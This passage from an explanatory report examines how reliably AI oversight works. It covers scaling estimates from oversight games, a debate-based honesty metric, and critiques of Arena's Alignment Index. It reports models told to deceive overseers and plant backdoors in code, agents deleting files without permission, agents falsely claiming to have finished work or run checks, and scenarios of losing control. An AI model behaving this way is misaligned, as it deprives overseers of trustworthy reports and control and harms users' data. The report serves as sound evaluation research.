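The 14 models' Arena scores ranged over 274 points, from 1,103 to 1,377, so every estimate for a 400-point gap comes from extending the fitted lines beyond the data. This makes a big difference in Backdoor Code, where even the strongest models tested didn't do significantly better than 50% against the weakest overseers. The 10% estimate depends on both lines staying straight, and Engels and colleagues assumed that neither side would reach its top plateau.

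The games were also much simpler than real oversight. The models tried to deceive their overseers because a prompt told them to, and many of the planted flaws would be obvious to a human programmer. In Wargames, Gemini 2.0 Flash was both a contestant and the judge. This could have biased the results somewhat, since Arena (2026) found that AI judges prefer their own answers 70% more often than humans do.

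The success rates are therefore useful mainly as a warning against assuming that oversight will keep working as the gap grows. A company couldn't use the 10% to forecast how its own monitor would perform, but it could apply the same method by rating its own monitor and agents in a realistic game and replacing the Arena scores with results on relevant tasks.

### Whether lying pays

*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) describes a hypothetical judge who believes whatever an AI model says. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer to school math problems more than 90% of the time, so this judge would usually be right. But the judge would be just as easy to convince if the model started lying. The judge's accuracy depends entirely on the model's goals, so it isn't a good measure of the oversight.

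They instead measure how much better an agent does by telling the truth:

agent score difference = log(p_true) − log(p_false)

p_true is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after hearing an agent argue for it, and p_false is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after hearing an agent argue for that one. The two don't have to add up to 1, because they come from separate trials. If they are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference between their natural logs is 0.29, so an agent does better by arguing for the true answer. For a judge who believes everything, both probabilities are 1 and the difference is zero.

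The expected agent score measures how persuasive the agent is overall:

expected agent score = q × log(p_true) + (1 − q) × log(p_false)

where q is the probability that the agent argues for the true answer. The evaluator can set q to one half or make it larger when honesty pays better. With q at one half, the agent in the example scores −0.37. If it always chooses the answer that pays better, it scores −0.22.

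This score serves the same purpose as general ability in the work of Engels and colleagues. The evaluator can plot the reward for honesty against it to see what happens as agents get stronger. An agent that gets better only at arguing for true answers raises both its expected score and the reward for honesty, while one that gets better only at lying raises its expected score but lowers the reward. The score has an advantage over Arena scores because it comes from the oversight method itself and doesn't depend on what chatbot users like. But it also changes with the judge and the questions, so agents tested under different conditions aren't comparable.

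In a small trial with 100 math problems, five agents and GPT-4o mini as the judge, debate rewarded honesty more than any other method, and the reward was larger for more persuasive agents. When the judge questioned a single agent instead, the reward for honesty was lower than if the judge had ignored the agent, and it showed no clear trend with persuasiveness. This fits Engels and colleagues' finding that debate doesn't get worse as debaters improve, at least among the models of that time. Both experiments used models that were told to lie and questions with known answers.

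The reward for honesty can help an evaluator choose between oversight methods, but it isn't a probability of failure. A difference of 0.29 means that an agent is rewarded less for lying than for being honest, but it might still lie if it has other reasons to.

### Comparison with aviation and nuclear power

Other dangerous technologies have numerical limits on failure. Engels and colleagues cite US rules that require aircraft to have fewer than 1 fatality per 100,000 hours and nuclear reactors to have less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year. Their own estimates are for a single use of oversight, so comparing them with a yearly limit depends on how often a company uses it. With one use per year, debate's failure rate of 48.3% would be nearly 5,000 times the reactor limit. A company that used oversight daily would need a failure rate of at most about 1 in 3.7 million per use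 to meet that limit.

On the logistic curve, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 requires the overseer to lead by 1,600 points, and 1 in 3.7 million requires about 2,600. The experiments are far too small to confirm such rates. In Wargames, each pair of models played 50 times, and even 50 straight wins would show only that the failure rate was probably below 6%.

Nesting doesn't help much when the failure rate must be as low as 1 in 10,000. For a general gap of 400 points, a one-step process needs a game that favors the overseer by 2,000 points to reach that rate, and a two-step process still needs an advantage of about 1,920.

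The risk also accumulates with repeated use. If each use has a probability p of causing a permanent loss of control, and the uses are independent, the probability of still being in control after k uses is (1 − p)^k. This drops below one half after seven uses if p is 10%, and after about 6,900 if p is 1 in 10,000.

Engels and colleagues suggest that success rates from more realistic games could be used to estimate the chance of losing control of a powerful AI system. Such an estimate would also need to include how likely the system is to try. In their games the system always tries, so the failure rate is closer to the worst case in the earlier formula. Most monitor failures would also be much less serious than a permanent loss of control, but the worst could do more damage than a reactor accident, so the reactor limit may be too loose for those.

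### The Arena's Alignment Index

On October 8, 2026, Arena introduced the Alignment Index, which compares 27 models using 90,000 sessions of agents working for real users. According to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report, the index focuses on three behaviors: doing things the user didn't ask for, attributing statements or facts to the wrong source, and falsely claiming to have finished. In the preliminary ranking, several OpenAI models were near the top, Claude Opus 5.5 was sixth and Claude Fable was ninth. Arena reported that newer generations of models scored better, but that even the best sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they hadn't.

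This index measures some of the side effects that ordinary ratings leave out, and it measures them in real work. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) criticizes judging alignment by scoring a model's outputs on fixed inputs, and the index partly answers that objection. It can support a claim such as "in the tasks Arena's users set, model A did these things less often than model B", but claiming more than that requires other evidence.

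A model's rank does not show how often it fails. The best of 27 models could still mislead its users in 1 session out of 50, about the rate of serious cases in Zhang's data. The sample size also limits what the index can show about rare failures. If the sessions were spread evenly, each model had about 3,300. Even a model with no failures in that many sessions could have a true failure rate of about 1 in 1,100, far above the reactor limit.

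The comparison between models is fair only if they did similar work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* warns that its results can't be used to compare models reliably, because each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions. Anyone ranking models based on real use has to either assign models to users at random or correct for differences between the tasks.

Capability can also affect the ranking, since an agent that completes its task has no failure to cover up. Suppose model A fails at 20% of its tasks and lies about 10% of those failures, while model B fails at 5% and lies about 20%. A misleads users in 2% of sessions and B in 1%, so B ranks higher, although it is twice as likely to lie when it fails. On harder tasks where both fail half the time, A would mislead users in 5% of sessions and B in 10%. Arena's finding that newer models score better could partly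 reflect fewer failures. Reporting false claims as a share of failed tasks would help separate honesty from capability.

Combining several behaviors into one score also hides differences in how much harm they do. A wrong citation, for example, usually does less harm than a deleted database. Some evidence suggests that a single score can still be meaningful. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) tested 24 models in 904 scenarios covering 37 kinds of behavior, and found that one general factor explained a substantial part of the differences between models. But this finding concerns which models behave better overall, and a model with a good average may still have one rare and dangerous fault. *EigenBench* (2025), which has models judge each other's values and gives more weight to judges that score well themselves, also explicitly measures average behavior.

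Indexes with similar names may measure different things. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (December 2026) introduced a Safety Index that measures whether models refuse harmful requests while answering harmless ones, including when users try common tricks to get around a refusal. A model could rank first on that index and still delete its users' files.

Arena's business is another reason for caution. According to IT之家, Arena announced the index together with a $200 million funding round and said the world needs a neutral third party to check whether AI is safe in real use. But *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Arena's paid evaluation service was bringing in $100 million a year by June, and the service's customers include model developers. This is a good reason for Arena to let outsiders check a sample of the sessions and their scores, though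 it doesn't show that the ranking is biased.

The index does little to support the claim that an agent will fail against a given defense, because ordinary users' sessions don't show what an agent could do if it were trying to cause harm. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) treats adversarial auditing as a separate method, alongside fixed tests and monitoring during training and real use.

A company choosing between two coding agents for work like that of Arena's users can reasonably try the higher-ranked one first. But to claim that the agent will delete files without permission in fewer than 1 in 1,000 sessions, the company would need to run about 3,000 sessions with its own tools and tasks and see no such deletion.
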